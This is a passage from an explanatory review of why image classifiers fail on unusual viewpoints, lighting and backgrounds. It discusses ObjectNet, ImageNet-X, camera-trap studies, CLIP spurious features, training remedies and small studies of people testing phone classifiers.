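Models trained on billions of captioned pictures have closed most of the gap. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their CLIP-type models with Google's SigLIP 2. None of the models had been trained specifically on ImageNet labels.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
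| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The largest models score higher on the shared ObjectNet classes than on ImageNet, but the ImageNet column covers 1,000 classes, many of them similar animals, so the scores don't show that odd angles and rooms have become easier than ordinary ones. A CLIP-type model also chooses only among the labels it receives, so a list of 113 would make its task easier than that of the 2019 networks, which had 1,000. Still, the rise from 29% to 88% is far too large for a shorter list to explain.

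Model size affects accuracy much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The largest Perception Encoder beats the small one by 7 points on ImageNet, 16 points on the ObjectNet classes that ImageNet shares, and 21 points on all 313 ObjectNet classes. The full set is harder partly because it includes objects that people also confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets. A small network in a phone app may have trouble with photographs that the largest models handle well.

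Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 81.0% on ObjectNet for its own vision encoder and 79.9% for a version of SigLIP 2 that scores 84.2% on ImageNet. The 79.9% is well below the 88.0% in the table, possibly because of differences in model size or the number of classes.

### Sixteen ways to differ from a typical picture

ObjectNet controls how people take photographs. ImageNet-X instead describes how ImageNet's existing photographs differ from typical pictures of their class. For each validation image, an annotator ticked any of 16 factors that differed and described the main difference in words. The factors include pose, background, brighter or darker light, and the following:

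- **Texture:** the surface differs, as on a shorn sheep.
- **Subcategory:** the object is a distinct type within its class, such as a minivan among cars.
- **Object blocking:** another object hides part of the one to be named.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then examined the errors of 2,200 models. For each factor they calculated:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on all images

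A ratio of 2 means that errors are twice as common on images with that factor as on images in general. One transformer misclassified 16% of all images. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of the images with each of those factors.

Other models had similar weaknesses, whatever their design or training method. The factors most closely tied to errors included texture, subcategory, unusual shapes, objects blocking the view, and several objects in one image. Pose, background, and brighter or darker light were less closely tied to errors. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor, but they were weakest on the same ones.

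Some kinds of object were exceptions. Darkness was among the factors most associated with the transformer's errors on clothing and household goods. The transformer classified dogs in different poses well but made more mistakes when the picture contained several objects.

### Why a common factor cannot have a high error ratio

Annotators ticked pose on about 80% of the images, and a factor that common cannot have a high error ratio, however harmful it is. Suppose a classifier makes 160 errors on 1,000 images, 800 of which have an unusual pose. Even if all 160 errors fall among those 800, the error rate on them is 20%, compared with 16% overall, so the ratio is only 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25.

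The same limit holds for any number of errors. The error ratio also equals the factor's share among the errors divided by its share among all images. The first share cannot exceed 100%, so:

highest possible error ratio = 1 ÷ share of images with the factor

Annotators ticked texture on only 878 images, less than 2%, so this limit does not stop its ratio from reaching 2 or more. Comparing pose and texture using all the ticked factors would favor pose from the start.

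Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping one main factor for each image. A language program compared the annotator's written description with the names of the ticked factors and chose the closest match. Pose was the main factor for 15,031 images, or 30%, which raises its limit to 3.3, and background was the main factor for 14,743, with a similar limit. The low ratios for pose and background therefore reflect these photographs and not just the arithmetic.

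Some of the problem remains, because pose and background together still account for 60% of the images. Their combined ratio therefore cannot exceed about 1.7, and they largely determine the average used to judge the other factors.

Assigning each image one main factor also leaves very few images for some factors. Brighter light was the main factor for 45 images, darker light for 123 and object blocking for 80. At a 16% error rate, a classifier would be wrong on about 7 of the 45 brighter images, so a few more or fewer errors would change the ratio a lot. Testing 2,200 models does not solve this, because they all classified the same 45 images. The finding that brightness matters little is therefore much less certain than the finding about pose.

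A factor with a ratio below 1 can still be harmful, because the ratio compares its error rate with that of the average image, which already differs from the typical ones. On typical pictures, 115 models better than ResNet-50 averaged 99.4% accuracy. If the transformer had a ratio of 0.9 for pose, it would still be wrong on 14% of the images that differ in pose, far more than the 0.6% error rate on typical pictures. This contrast exaggerates the effect of pose, because the researchers defined typical pictures as the ones that ResNet-50 labeled correctly with the highest confidence.

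### How this fits with tests that change one factor

Changing the pose or background caused many errors in the tests with rendered objects and composites. ImageNet-X seems to contradict this, but the changes were very different in size. In ImageNet-X, an object has a different pose if it faces left instead of right, or merely sits in another part of the frame. The annotators' most common one-word descriptions included "close-up", "top-view" and "facing-left". In PUG: ImageNet, the tipped objects leaned by at least 45 degrees.

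The classifiers had also been trained on images with similar variation. Annotators described 12,000 training images in the same way, and the factors occurred about as often as in the validation images. They ticked pose on 86% of the training images. A classifier trained on thousands of dogs facing left and right should recognize dogs facing either way, but it may not recognize a dog on its back.

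A rendered test measures what happens when one object turns and nothing else changes. ImageNet-X compares photographs of different objects, so it shows which factors accompany errors, not which ones cause them. For example, an unusual breed of dog may also have an unusual coat and live in an unusual place, and any of these could cause an error.

Wrong labels may also explain part of the pattern. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models were least accurate. Subcategory is a likely example, because an annotator who does not recognize a rare breed may mislabel it.

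### Side effects of altering the training pictures

Engineers often use data augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random, for instance by cropping them or changing their colors, so that a classifier learns to ignore such differences. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with different strengths of three alterations and measured how the error ratios changed.

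| Alteration | Error ratio fell for | Error ratio rose for |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | pose, partly visible objects, pattern | subcategory |
| Random color and brightness changes | color, darker light | pose |
| Blur | texture, subcategory | pose |

The researchers concluded that each alteration helps with some factors and harms others. That may be too pessimistic, because a factor's ratio can rise without any new errors. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of all images and on 18% of those with an unusual pose, a ratio of 0.9. If color changes in training reduce its overall error rate to 18% by fixing only color-related errors, the ratio for pose rises to 1.0, although the network handles unusual poses as well as before. The table shows that augmentation changes the mix of errors, but not that stronger color changes made the network worse at recognizing objects in unusual poses.

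Augmentation can raise accuracy on difficult photographs overall. When Bolya and colleagues added heavy cropping, brightness and color changes, and mirror images to the training of a CLIP-type model, its accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.4 points.

### Animals in familiar and unfamiliar places

Animals are a natural test of context because people cannot pose them and many live in only a few kinds of place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from Clarifai, a commercial service. Clarifai's first label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five highest-scoring labels included "water" and "seashore", but none named the animal.

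For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one spot and take pictures when an animal sets them off. The background is nearly the same in every picture from a given trap, and no photographer chooses the angle or waits for good light. The pictures covered 15 animal classes. The researchers trained Inception-v3 on pictures from 10 places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on other days and at 9 new places in the same region.

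| What the classifier received | Errors, familiar places | Errors, new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

On whole pictures, errors more than doubled in new places. Cropping to the animal halved the error rate in both kinds of place, but the rate in new places was still 2.4 times the rate in familiar ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the only cause. Some background remains inside the crop, and the cameras also differed in their angle and type of flash. The familiar places may also have been unusually easy, because the training and test pictures came from alternate days, and the same coyote could have walked past the same bush on both. The mix of species was similar in both sets of places, so it probably does not explain the difference.

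Accuracy can fall even further in a different region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, blame new backgrounds and species missing from the training pictures. They propose using a general animal detector to find the animal, then training a classifier on a small number of labeled pictures from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) uses camera-trap pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest, and lists poor light at night, motion blur, plants in the way and animals too close to the camera as further difficulties.

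CLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures than these classifiers, so it might depend less on the setting. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* with CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. One group of photographs shows each animal in a common setting, and the other shows it in a plausible but less common one, such as a polar bear on grass. The photographs are unedited, so they don't have the seams found in composites.

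CLIP models were notably less accurate on the uncommon settings, regardless of their training data or network design. The change of setting had little effect on models trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP models rely on the background at least as much as ImageNet models do. They add that earlier tests may have made CLIP look better than it is, because researchers designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

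The same objection applies to CounterAnimal in reverse. According to a summary of the study, *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), the easy group consists of animals in common settings that CLIP models label correctly. If researchers choose pictures by how well CLIP labels them, the selection itself creates some of the gap between the groups, and other models will show a smaller gap. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP can fail when an animal is in an unusual place, but it doesn't reliably show that CLIP fails this way more often than other models.

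A later study, *From What to How* (2025), measured whether a model could tell real pictures of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue for it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, which score each label by adding up weighted features. It did worse when a label had two meanings or when the picture contained writing. These results are more favorable to CLIP than those from CounterAnimal, but they do not directly contradict them, because a model may recognize that an empty snowfield is not a polar bear and still fail to recognize a polar bear on grass. Both studies found that larger CLIP models did better.

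The effect of missing cues also depends on the animal or object. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy 89 models lost on each class when the usual cues were weak or missing. Classes that lost a lot of accuracy with one model tended to lose a lot with another, with an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. So if one app needs a familiar background to recognize a certain object, another app may well need it too.

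### When the scoring is wrong

All these results depend on what counts as an error. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes and allowed more than one correct label per image. About 38% of the images needed several labels. For almost 10%, none of the new labels matched the original one, and another 4% showed nothing from the ImageNet list.

Wrong test labels favor classifiers trained on ImageNet, because the training labels contain similar mistakes. On images with a wrong original label and a single correct new one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%, although EVA-02 had been far ahead when scored against the original labels.

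Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. GPT-4o was almost perfect when choosing between the right label and three random wrong ones, but its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the wrong labels were ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. Chat assistants also sometimes give a name that is not on the list they were told to choose from. GPT-4o did this for 5% of the images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 27%. Replacing such answers with the most similar label on the list, instead of counting them as errors, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 1.

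Scoring can make a condition look more harmful than it is. In ImageNet-X, the presence of several objects in one picture was among the factors tied to errors, but some of the answers counted as errors correctly named an object that the label left out. ObjectNet has the same weakness, because each photograph has only one accepted label. If a worker photographed a banana next to a bowl and the classifier answered "bowl", that counted as an error, even though a person holding the phone could see that the picture did contain a bowl.

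## Training experiments: where the sensitivities come from and what reduces them

In the tests so far, researchers gave altered pictures to classifiers that were already trained. They can also alter the training pictures and see which errors appear or disappear. This is better evidence of where the errors come from.

### Why a classifier learns the grass

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. In its training pictures, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The animal's shape is harder to read than the ground. In half of the pictures, the shape is clear, and judging by it is always right. In the other half, the animal is small or partly hidden, and judging by shape is right only 80% of the time.

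| Cue the classifier uses | Accuracy on pictures like the training ones | Accuracy on cows on a beach |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Ground only | 95% | 0% |
| Both | 97.5% | 50% |

The best rule for using both cues is to go by the shape when it is clear and by the ground when it is not, because the ground is then right more often (95% against 80%). This cuts training errors to 2.5%, from 10% with shape alone, so training strengthens the response to grass. On a beach, the same rule labels every cow with an unclear shape a camel. The classifier can also be confident in this error. An unclear but cow-like shape favors "cow" by 4 to 1, while the sand favors "camel" by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 4 for "camel", or 83% confidence.

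As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the usual training formula also does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple cue that works. A network can make the opposite error too, and label a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep". Collecting more photographs seldom helps, because cows graze on grass in real life as well. A collection ten times as large would probably still show about 95% of them on grass.

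### When the shape alone would be enough

In this example the ground is useful because the shape is sometimes unclear. But classifiers also use backgrounds when the object is easy to see, so unclear shapes can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which the shape always determines the label, and found two reasons why classifiers still learn to use the background.

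They analyzed linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Suppose a positive score means "cow", and the background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With enough training, such a classifier settles on the smallest weights that put every training picture at least 1 point on the correct side of zero. If it uses shape alone, the weights it needs grow with the number of pictures, perhaps because a larger collection contains more odd cases. Giving the background some weight keeps the weights smaller overall. The background helps put most pictures on the correct side, so the shape weights only have to be large enough for the exceptions, the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

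How far this goes depends on a ratio, *r*, the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for all the pictures:

1 − 2√*r* ≤ background weight ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so a cow that scored 1 on grass scores at most −0.2 on sand and is labeled "camel". If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole collection, *r* is 1, the background weight is at most 0, and grass no longer counts in favor of "cow".

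The other reason is the order of learning. At the start of training, every picture pushes the weights about equally hard. Since 95 of every 100 pictures push the background weight up and only 5 push it down, it grows quickly. As the errors shrink, the pushes weaken, leaving little force to undo the early growth. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the influence of the background relative to the shape fades only as 1/ln(*t*), where *t* is the training time. Halving the influence at 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps.

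Repeating common pictures can be enough to create a shortcut in a neural network. In one experiment, researchers took pictures in which an added cue agreed with the label as often as it disagreed, then copied the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies contained nothing new, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

Another of their experiments is relevant to lighting. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using pictures, most of which were tinted blue and a minority green. The tint did not predict the label, but accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were greenish, because the network had learned a subtle relationship between the color channels.

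The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the network experiments used small, artificial tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that even these simple cases involve several separate mechanisms, and they leave open whether one remedy could address them all.

### What photographers leave out

People mostly photograph objects upright, from the front, in good light and in their usual place. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls the excess of upright poses and ideal lighting in internet pictures "photographer's bias".

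These habits cause two different problems. Showing objects in their usual places can create a shortcut, because grass then predicts "cow". Showing them upright leaves a gap in the training data, so a network has almost no examples of what a bus looks like on its roof. It doesn't create a shortcut, because buses, cows and chairs are all upright and the pose barely helps to tell them apart. Breaking a shortcut takes pictures that separate the cue from the label, while filling a gap takes pictures of the missing condition.

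### Controlling the backgrounds

*PUG* includes PUG: Animals, a set of 215,040 rendered pictures made for training experiments. It shows 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It was right on more than 99% of the training pictures and 80% of those with new backgrounds. When they trained on only 30 backgrounds, accuracy on the other 34 was much lower.

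Every animal appeared on every training background, so the classifier could not learn to predict the label from the background. New backgrounds still caused errors, even though the test was easy in one respect: the animals were the same 3D models in training and testing. The comparison between 50 and 30 backgrounds may not isolate the effect of variety, because if the researchers used all the pictures for each background, the smaller set also had 40% fewer pictures.

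They then added the missing backgrounds to the training set, but only for some of the animals. Accuracy fell on the combinations that were still missing, probably because the addition created a shortcut. If only ten animals appear in the museum, the museum background predicts one of those ten. Similarly, adding beach photographs of cows and no other animal could lead a classifier to associate beaches with cows. This explanation is incomplete, because adding missing textures for only some animals did help once at least ten animals had appeared in every texture. For size, a network trained on medium-sized animals did well on small and large ones, while one trained only on small animals did worse on the other sizes.

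### New combinations of object and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, kept the number of training pictures constant and changed only their variety. One of their datasets contains rendered street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of direction, for 25 combinations. They set aside five for testing, with each model and each range appearing once, and trained convolutional networks on more and more of the other 20. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognize the Thunderbird from the side. They ran the same experiment with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

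More variety substantially improved the networks' results on combinations they had never seen, but somewhat worsened their results on familiar ones, each of which now had fewer pictures. The researchers checked that the gain did not arise just because the training angles were closer to the test angles. However, the main score combines how well the networks identified the object and the direction. Neither part always improved when measured separately, so it is uncertain how much better the networks became at naming objects.

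Networks trained on only one of the two tasks did far better on new combinations than networks trained on both, and widening the shared network did not close the gap. This is mildly encouraging for ordinary classifiers, which only have to name the object.

If the result carries over to photographs, a suitcase app would not need pictures of every object from every side, because side views of other objects would help. But each direction appeared in training with at least some objects, so the main experiments give no reason to expect success from a direction missing for all objects, such as from below.

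### Replacing the background in training

Software can break the link between cows and grass in training pictures without new photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses one program to find the object and another to fill the hole it leaves in the picture, then places the object on a randomly chosen filled-in background. Cutting away the background of every picture before classifying it would be simpler, but that requires a reliable cut-out each time and slows the classifier down.

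*ForAug* (2025) also varies the object's size and position. It takes the background from the same photograph, another photograph of the same class, or a photograph of any class, and mixes the resulting images with unedited photographs. The extra processing adds no measurable training time.

In the cow example, if half of the training pictures keep their original ground and the other half get grass or sand at random, 72.5% of the cows stand on grass. The ground then favors the usual animal by only 2.6 to 1, less than the 4 to 1 from an unclear shape, so the best rule is always to go by the shape. Accuracy on beaches rises from 50% to 90%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from 97.5% to 90% because the classifier no longer uses a cue that is usually right. The drop will be largest for small objects, which even people have trouble naming without the scene.

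Replacing backgrounds therefore works well when familiar backgrounds appear in unfamiliar pairings. It works less well for places that look like nothing in the training set, as the 80% in PUG: Animals suggests, unless the pool of backgrounds is very large.

### Training on more viewpoints

When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on odd poses of 30 objects, it learned those objects but still failed on most poses of new ones. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) used far more objects in *Omniview-Tuning*, collecting 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000. Some pictures were rendered from 3D models, and others came from videos of real objects. A vision-language model wrote the captions. It often misnamed objects seen from odd angles, so the researchers told it the correct category first.

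They used these pictures to adjust CLIP after its normal training. The adjustment makes the features that CLIP computes for different views of one object more similar, concentrating on the views whose features differ most from the rest. It changes only a small set of added weights, which limits the computation needed and preserves what CLIP already does well. An earlier method, VIAT, needed about 400 hours of GPU time to train a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects.

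| Version of CLIP | Average change on three viewpoint tests | Average change on tests of other differences, such as sketches |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | +9.6 points | −2.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | +10.2 points | −1.4 points |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | +8.9 points | −0.2 points |

These gains are on separate test collections, so the training seems to carry over to new objects, and Ruan and colleagues say the same of VIAT. But the objects may not be entirely new, because one of the viewpoint tests and part of the training pictures come from the same earlier project. The rendered views were also all from above the horizontal, so there is little reason to expect the same gain for a bus on its roof.

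### Training on more kinds of light

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* tests whether a network does better if it learns to represent the light instead of ignoring it. The researchers rendered about 100,000 views inside a virtual house, each in ten kinds of light. They trained one part of the network's output to be similar for views of the same place in different light, and another part, an eighth of the output, to be similar for pictures taken in the same light. They then froze the network and trained only a final step to name objects.

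On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 20.2% to 21.7%. Both figures are low because the network had learned from a virtual house, not from ImageNet photographs. ImageNet also doesn't test performance in difficult light. On ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light, the network scored 28.9%, against 28.7% with ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. It got better at identifying the type of lighting (52.8% against 50.1%), but this evidently did little to help it name objects. Leaving out the part of the output devoted to light raised the object score slightly, to 29.9%.

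When the researchers replaced the rendered light with software changes to brightness, contrast and color, the advantage over ordinary training shrank to half a point or less. This fits the finding from real cameras that editing photographs is a poor substitute for taking them in different light. So far, lighting-aware training has shown a small general benefit but no clear benefit in the dark, where it would be most useful.

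### A robot that stopped using color

Training a network to be less sensitive to lighting can also make it less sensitive to something useful. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied models that move a robot arm based on camera pictures and a written instruction. In a simulator, a spotlight with random settings cut one model's success rate on a set of tasks from 89.4% to 7.8%. The usual defense is to change the colors, brightness and contrast of the training pictures at random. With this training, the model succeeded 91.6% of the time under the same kind of spotlight.

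The retrained model did just as well on gray pictures (90.5%), whereas the original model scored only 10.0%. The simulator tasks rarely depended on color, so training had not penalized the model for discarding it. On a real robot, the researchers added a task that did depend on color, picking up either a red or a blue ball as instructed.

| Changes to the training pictures | Red or blue ball, normal light | Red or blue ball, spotlight | Task without a color choice, normal light | Task without a color choice, spotlight |
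|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 21.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| Hue, brightness and others | 48.8% | 37.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| The same, but hue unchanged | 95.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 67.5% |

In normal light, the model trained with changes in hue succeeded about half the time, no better than a robot that never dropped a ball but chose at random. In 90% of its failures, it had grasped the wrong ball. Leaving hue unchanged during training avoided this and kept the protection against spotlights, even though the spotlights were colored.

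Each figure comes from 40 or 80 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. A second model stayed between 40% and 51.3% on the red-or-blue task in normal light however it was trained, apparently because it was already bad at telling colors apart. The experiment used robots, but the mechanism would apply equally to a classifier that has to tell lemons from limes. ImageNet-X showed a milder version of it, in which altering the training pictures changed the mix of errors. Judging such training therefore requires testing both in new light and on objects that differ only in color.

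### Correcting the picture before classifying it

Singhal and colleagues change the picture and leave the classifier as it is. Their method, FOCAL, produces many versions of a photograph, picks the most typical-looking one and passes it to the classifier. To pick, it combines a score for how strongly CLIP matches the version to some label with a score for how well an image generator can remove noise added to the version. Removing noise is easier when the picture resembles the generator's training images. For viewpoints, a separate program builds a 3D model from the single photograph and renders it every 30 degrees all the way around.

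Accuracy rose from 12% to 62% on rendered objects seen from their worst viewpoints, and by 43.8 points on video frames of real objects where the classifier's confidence in the right label had been below 30%. These gains are inflated because the researchers picked views on which the classifier did badly, so almost any other view, even a random one, would have been an improvement. Accuracy on the average photograph has much less room to improve.

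FOCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average on photographs that the researchers had tinted in software, and by 4.1 points on photographs with altered contrast. Specialized programs that learn color correction from examples still did better. In a small comparison on pictures rotated in the plane, accuracy was 72.1% with FOCAL, 72.0% with training on rotated pictures, and 73.2% with both.

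FOCAL retrains nothing, so it can work on objects and conditions that were missing from the classifier's training images, as long as one of the versions resembles those images. But a search over colors typically takes 50 to 100 trial pictures per photograph, and someone has to decide beforehand whether to vary the angle, the color or something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest running FOCAL only when a picture looks unusual, and a simple check could tell upright pictures from rotated ones 95% of the time.

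Changing the viewpoint is also limited by what the photograph shows. A program can turn a picture upright without losing anything, but if a photograph shows only the side of a suitcase, the program has to generate the front, and it may generate the front of something else. A person with a phone can walk around the suitcase and photograph the real front.

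## Classroom and workshop studies: people trying a classifier with a camera

Lay users, meaning people without training in machine learning, can test how viewpoint affects a classifier by walking around an object, such as a suitcase, with a phone. They can also test lighting by switching on a lamp, and context by clearing the table or moving the object somewhere else. Researchers have observed students, children and paid online workers doing this in several small studies. The results show which comparisons people think of and how often they leave a plausible explanation untested.

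### A web page with a heat map

Wang and An's suitcase app was meant to help designers understand a ready-made classifier before they build with it. It is a web page that opens from a QR code, so users don't have to install anything. The page downloads MobileNet to the phone, takes a picture with the rear camera and displays the three labels with the highest confidence. For each label, it draws a heat map of red squares over the picture, and a slider sets how much an area must contribute to the label for its square to appear.

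The heat map comes from the end of the network. By that stage MobileNet has reduced the picture to a grid of 7 by 7 squares and measured how strongly each of many learned patterns is present in each square. Every label has a weight for every pattern. Leaving out a constant, the calculation for one label is:

contribution of a square = sum over all patterns of (label's weight for the pattern × strength of the pattern in the square)

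score of the label = average contribution of the 49 squares

The map therefore shows which parts of the image contributed to a label's score, but not why. A red square on a shoe could be due to the shoe's color, its outline or a shadow. The map also can't isolate the effect of lighting, because light falls on every square.

The app was part of a course for 30 industrial design students, 21 bachelor's and 9 master's, who had taken no courses on AI. A video lecture introduced it, with instructions to try it on things around them, keep screenshots and share interesting ones. Three students, whom Wang and An call Jill, Ada and Sam, then gave in-depth interviews. The researchers sorted their examples into three activities: collecting striking results, inferring causes and testing those inferences.

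### Collecting and inferring

Jill photographed a TV remote control, which the classifier named correctly with 100% confidence. The lecture had mentioned that some internet pictures reach 100%, perhaps because they were in the training set, but that could not explain the result for a photograph Jill had just taken. Sam chose a chair on a book cover, which the classifier labeled "plunger" with 56.5% confidence. Sam found this funny but understandable, since the two look alike. (Wang and An give the same 56.5% for the shoe labeled "sandal", so one of the figures may be a mistake.) Examples like these give users a sense of what a classifier can do, but without a second picture to compare, it is hard to tell what caused each result.

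Jill and Ada offered explanations for other examples. When Jill's hair clip lay next to some cables, the classifier labeled it "snorkel", and Jill reasoned that a cable looks like a snorkel's tube. Ada thought the classifier might have treated the shoe's differently colored upper and lower parts as two objects. She also pointed to the poor lighting.

These explanations are plausible, since the pasted elephant showed that a nearby object can change a label, and poor light can cause errors. But Wang and An do not report a picture of the clip without the cables, or of the shoe in better light. The table lists these two cases beside the ones the students did test.

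| Result | Student's explanation | Comparison reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hair clip labeled "snorkel" | cables resemble a snorkel's tube | none |
| Shoe labeled "sandal" | two-part color pattern, poor light | none |
| Suitcase labeled "forklift" | side view | front views against a side view |
| Smartwatch recognized with low confidence | dark screen | screen on against screen off |
| Smartwatch labeled "remote control" | no arm | on the wrist, off the wrist, on a bottle |

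Ada concluded from the suitcase that the classifier "doesn't seem to understand perspective". That conclusion is much broader than one example can support. Tests with rendered objects show that classifiers recognize objects fairly well after some rotations and badly after others.

### Four pictures of a smartwatch

Sam's test was the most careful of the three students' examples. Sam guessed that the classifier would be more confident in the label "digital watch" when the clock face was visible, then photographed the watch on the wrist from the same angle with the screen on and off. Confidence was 82.3% with the screen on and 29.1% with it off.

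The drop from 82.3% to 29.1% is large. The classifier's confidence in "digital watch" went from 4.6 times its confidence in all the other labels combined to 0.41 times, about an eleventh of the earlier ratio. The score for "digital watch" fell by about 2.4 relative to the other labels, four times the shift that changed the top label from "suitcase" to "forklift" in the invented example.

Sam then guessed that the arm also helped. The classifier labeled the watch a "remote control" when it was off the wrist with its screen on, but a digital watch again when it was wrapped around a bottle. This shows that the classifier did not need skin or a hand to recognize the watch.

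The bottle may have helped by bending the strap rather than by looking like an arm, since a watch lying on a table often has a flat, open strap. A picture of the watch with its strap fastened around nothing would help to separate these explanations. The screen test is also ambiguous, because a lit screen adds a clock face but is also a bright patch that can change the phone's automatic exposure. Sam could have checked whether the brightness mattered by lighting the screen with something other than a clock.

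### What more photographs would add

Wang and An describe one picture for each version of the watch. A single pair of pictures can mislead, because a hand-held phone never takes quite the same picture twice. Suppose a classifier names a shoe correctly in 70% of photographs, whatever the light. A student who takes one picture in dim light and one in bright light has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that only the dim one will be misclassified, which would look like proof that the light caused the error.

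With five pictures in each light, the chance of getting five wrong answers in dim light and five right ones in bright light falls to 0.04%. This figure holds only if the pictures are separate attempts. Five shots in a burst are nearly the same picture, so it is better to put the phone down and aim again between shots. Alternating between dim and bright light also helps, because fading daylight or a nudge to the shoe will then affect both sets about equally.

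Repetition shows that a difference is real, while changing one thing at a time helps to show what caused it. If Jill had taken ten pictures of the clip beside the cables and ten of it on a bare shelf, the results might have been perfectly consistent and still not have shown whether the cables or the shelf mattered. Three arrangements on the same table would say more:

- **Clip and cables together:** this is the original result, "snorkel".
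- **Clip alone:** if the answer is still "snorkel", the cables were not needed.
- **Cables alone:** if the answer is "snorkel" here too, the clip was not needed.

If only the first arrangement gives "snorkel", Jill was right that the combination matters. Replacing the cables with a straight ruler could then help to show whether they matter because they look like a tube.

Ada's two explanations would need separate tests, one with a brighter lamp and one with tape over the color boundary. The lamp test is harder than it sounds because the camera adjusts its exposure automatically and shadows move.

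The cases show that people with no training can devise a controlled comparison with a phone and a bottle, but not how many would. Two of the three interviewed students reportedly ran tests. Even if the researchers had picked the three at random, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 9% to 99% of such students running tests. The students also chose which examples to talk about, and may have favored neat experiments over abandoned ones because they make better stories.

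### What a hundred workers varied

In a larger study, *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted what people change when working alone. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About half had never heard of machine learning or did not know what it does.

Each worker chose three similar objects at home, such as three spice jars, and took 30 training photographs of each. The researchers' server used these to retrain the last layer of Inception-v3. The worker then tested the classifier with 15 new photographs and repeated the training and testing once. In the instructions, the researchers asked for a classifier that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test, but the test only checked the quality of the photographs.

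The table gives the number of workers who varied each condition for at least one object in the first round.

| What varied | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint, including position in the frame | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Light | 19 | 6 |
| None of these | 23 | 30 |

Fewer workers varied the light than any other factor. Of the 19 who did, only four changed the light in one place while training. Most of the others got different light because they had moved to another spot. In testing, 94 of the 100 workers did nothing that could have revealed a problem with light. Workers probably varied less in testing partly because they took only five test pictures of each object, compared with 30 for training.

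Five of the 23 workers who varied nothing in training avoided variety on purpose, saying that consistency was important. One of them wanted the pictures to look similar. Many others expected the classifier to read the writing on the package. *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024) reports a related mistake among children, who often assume that a classifier can already do things it hasn't been trained to do.

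Varying a condition for some objects but not others may be worse than not varying it at all, because the classifier can learn to use that condition as a shortcut for telling the objects apart. Of the 100 workers, 47 varied some condition for only one or two of their three objects. One worker suspected the background, thinking that a black stove behind the curry had looked like the cumin's black cap, and proposed changing its color.

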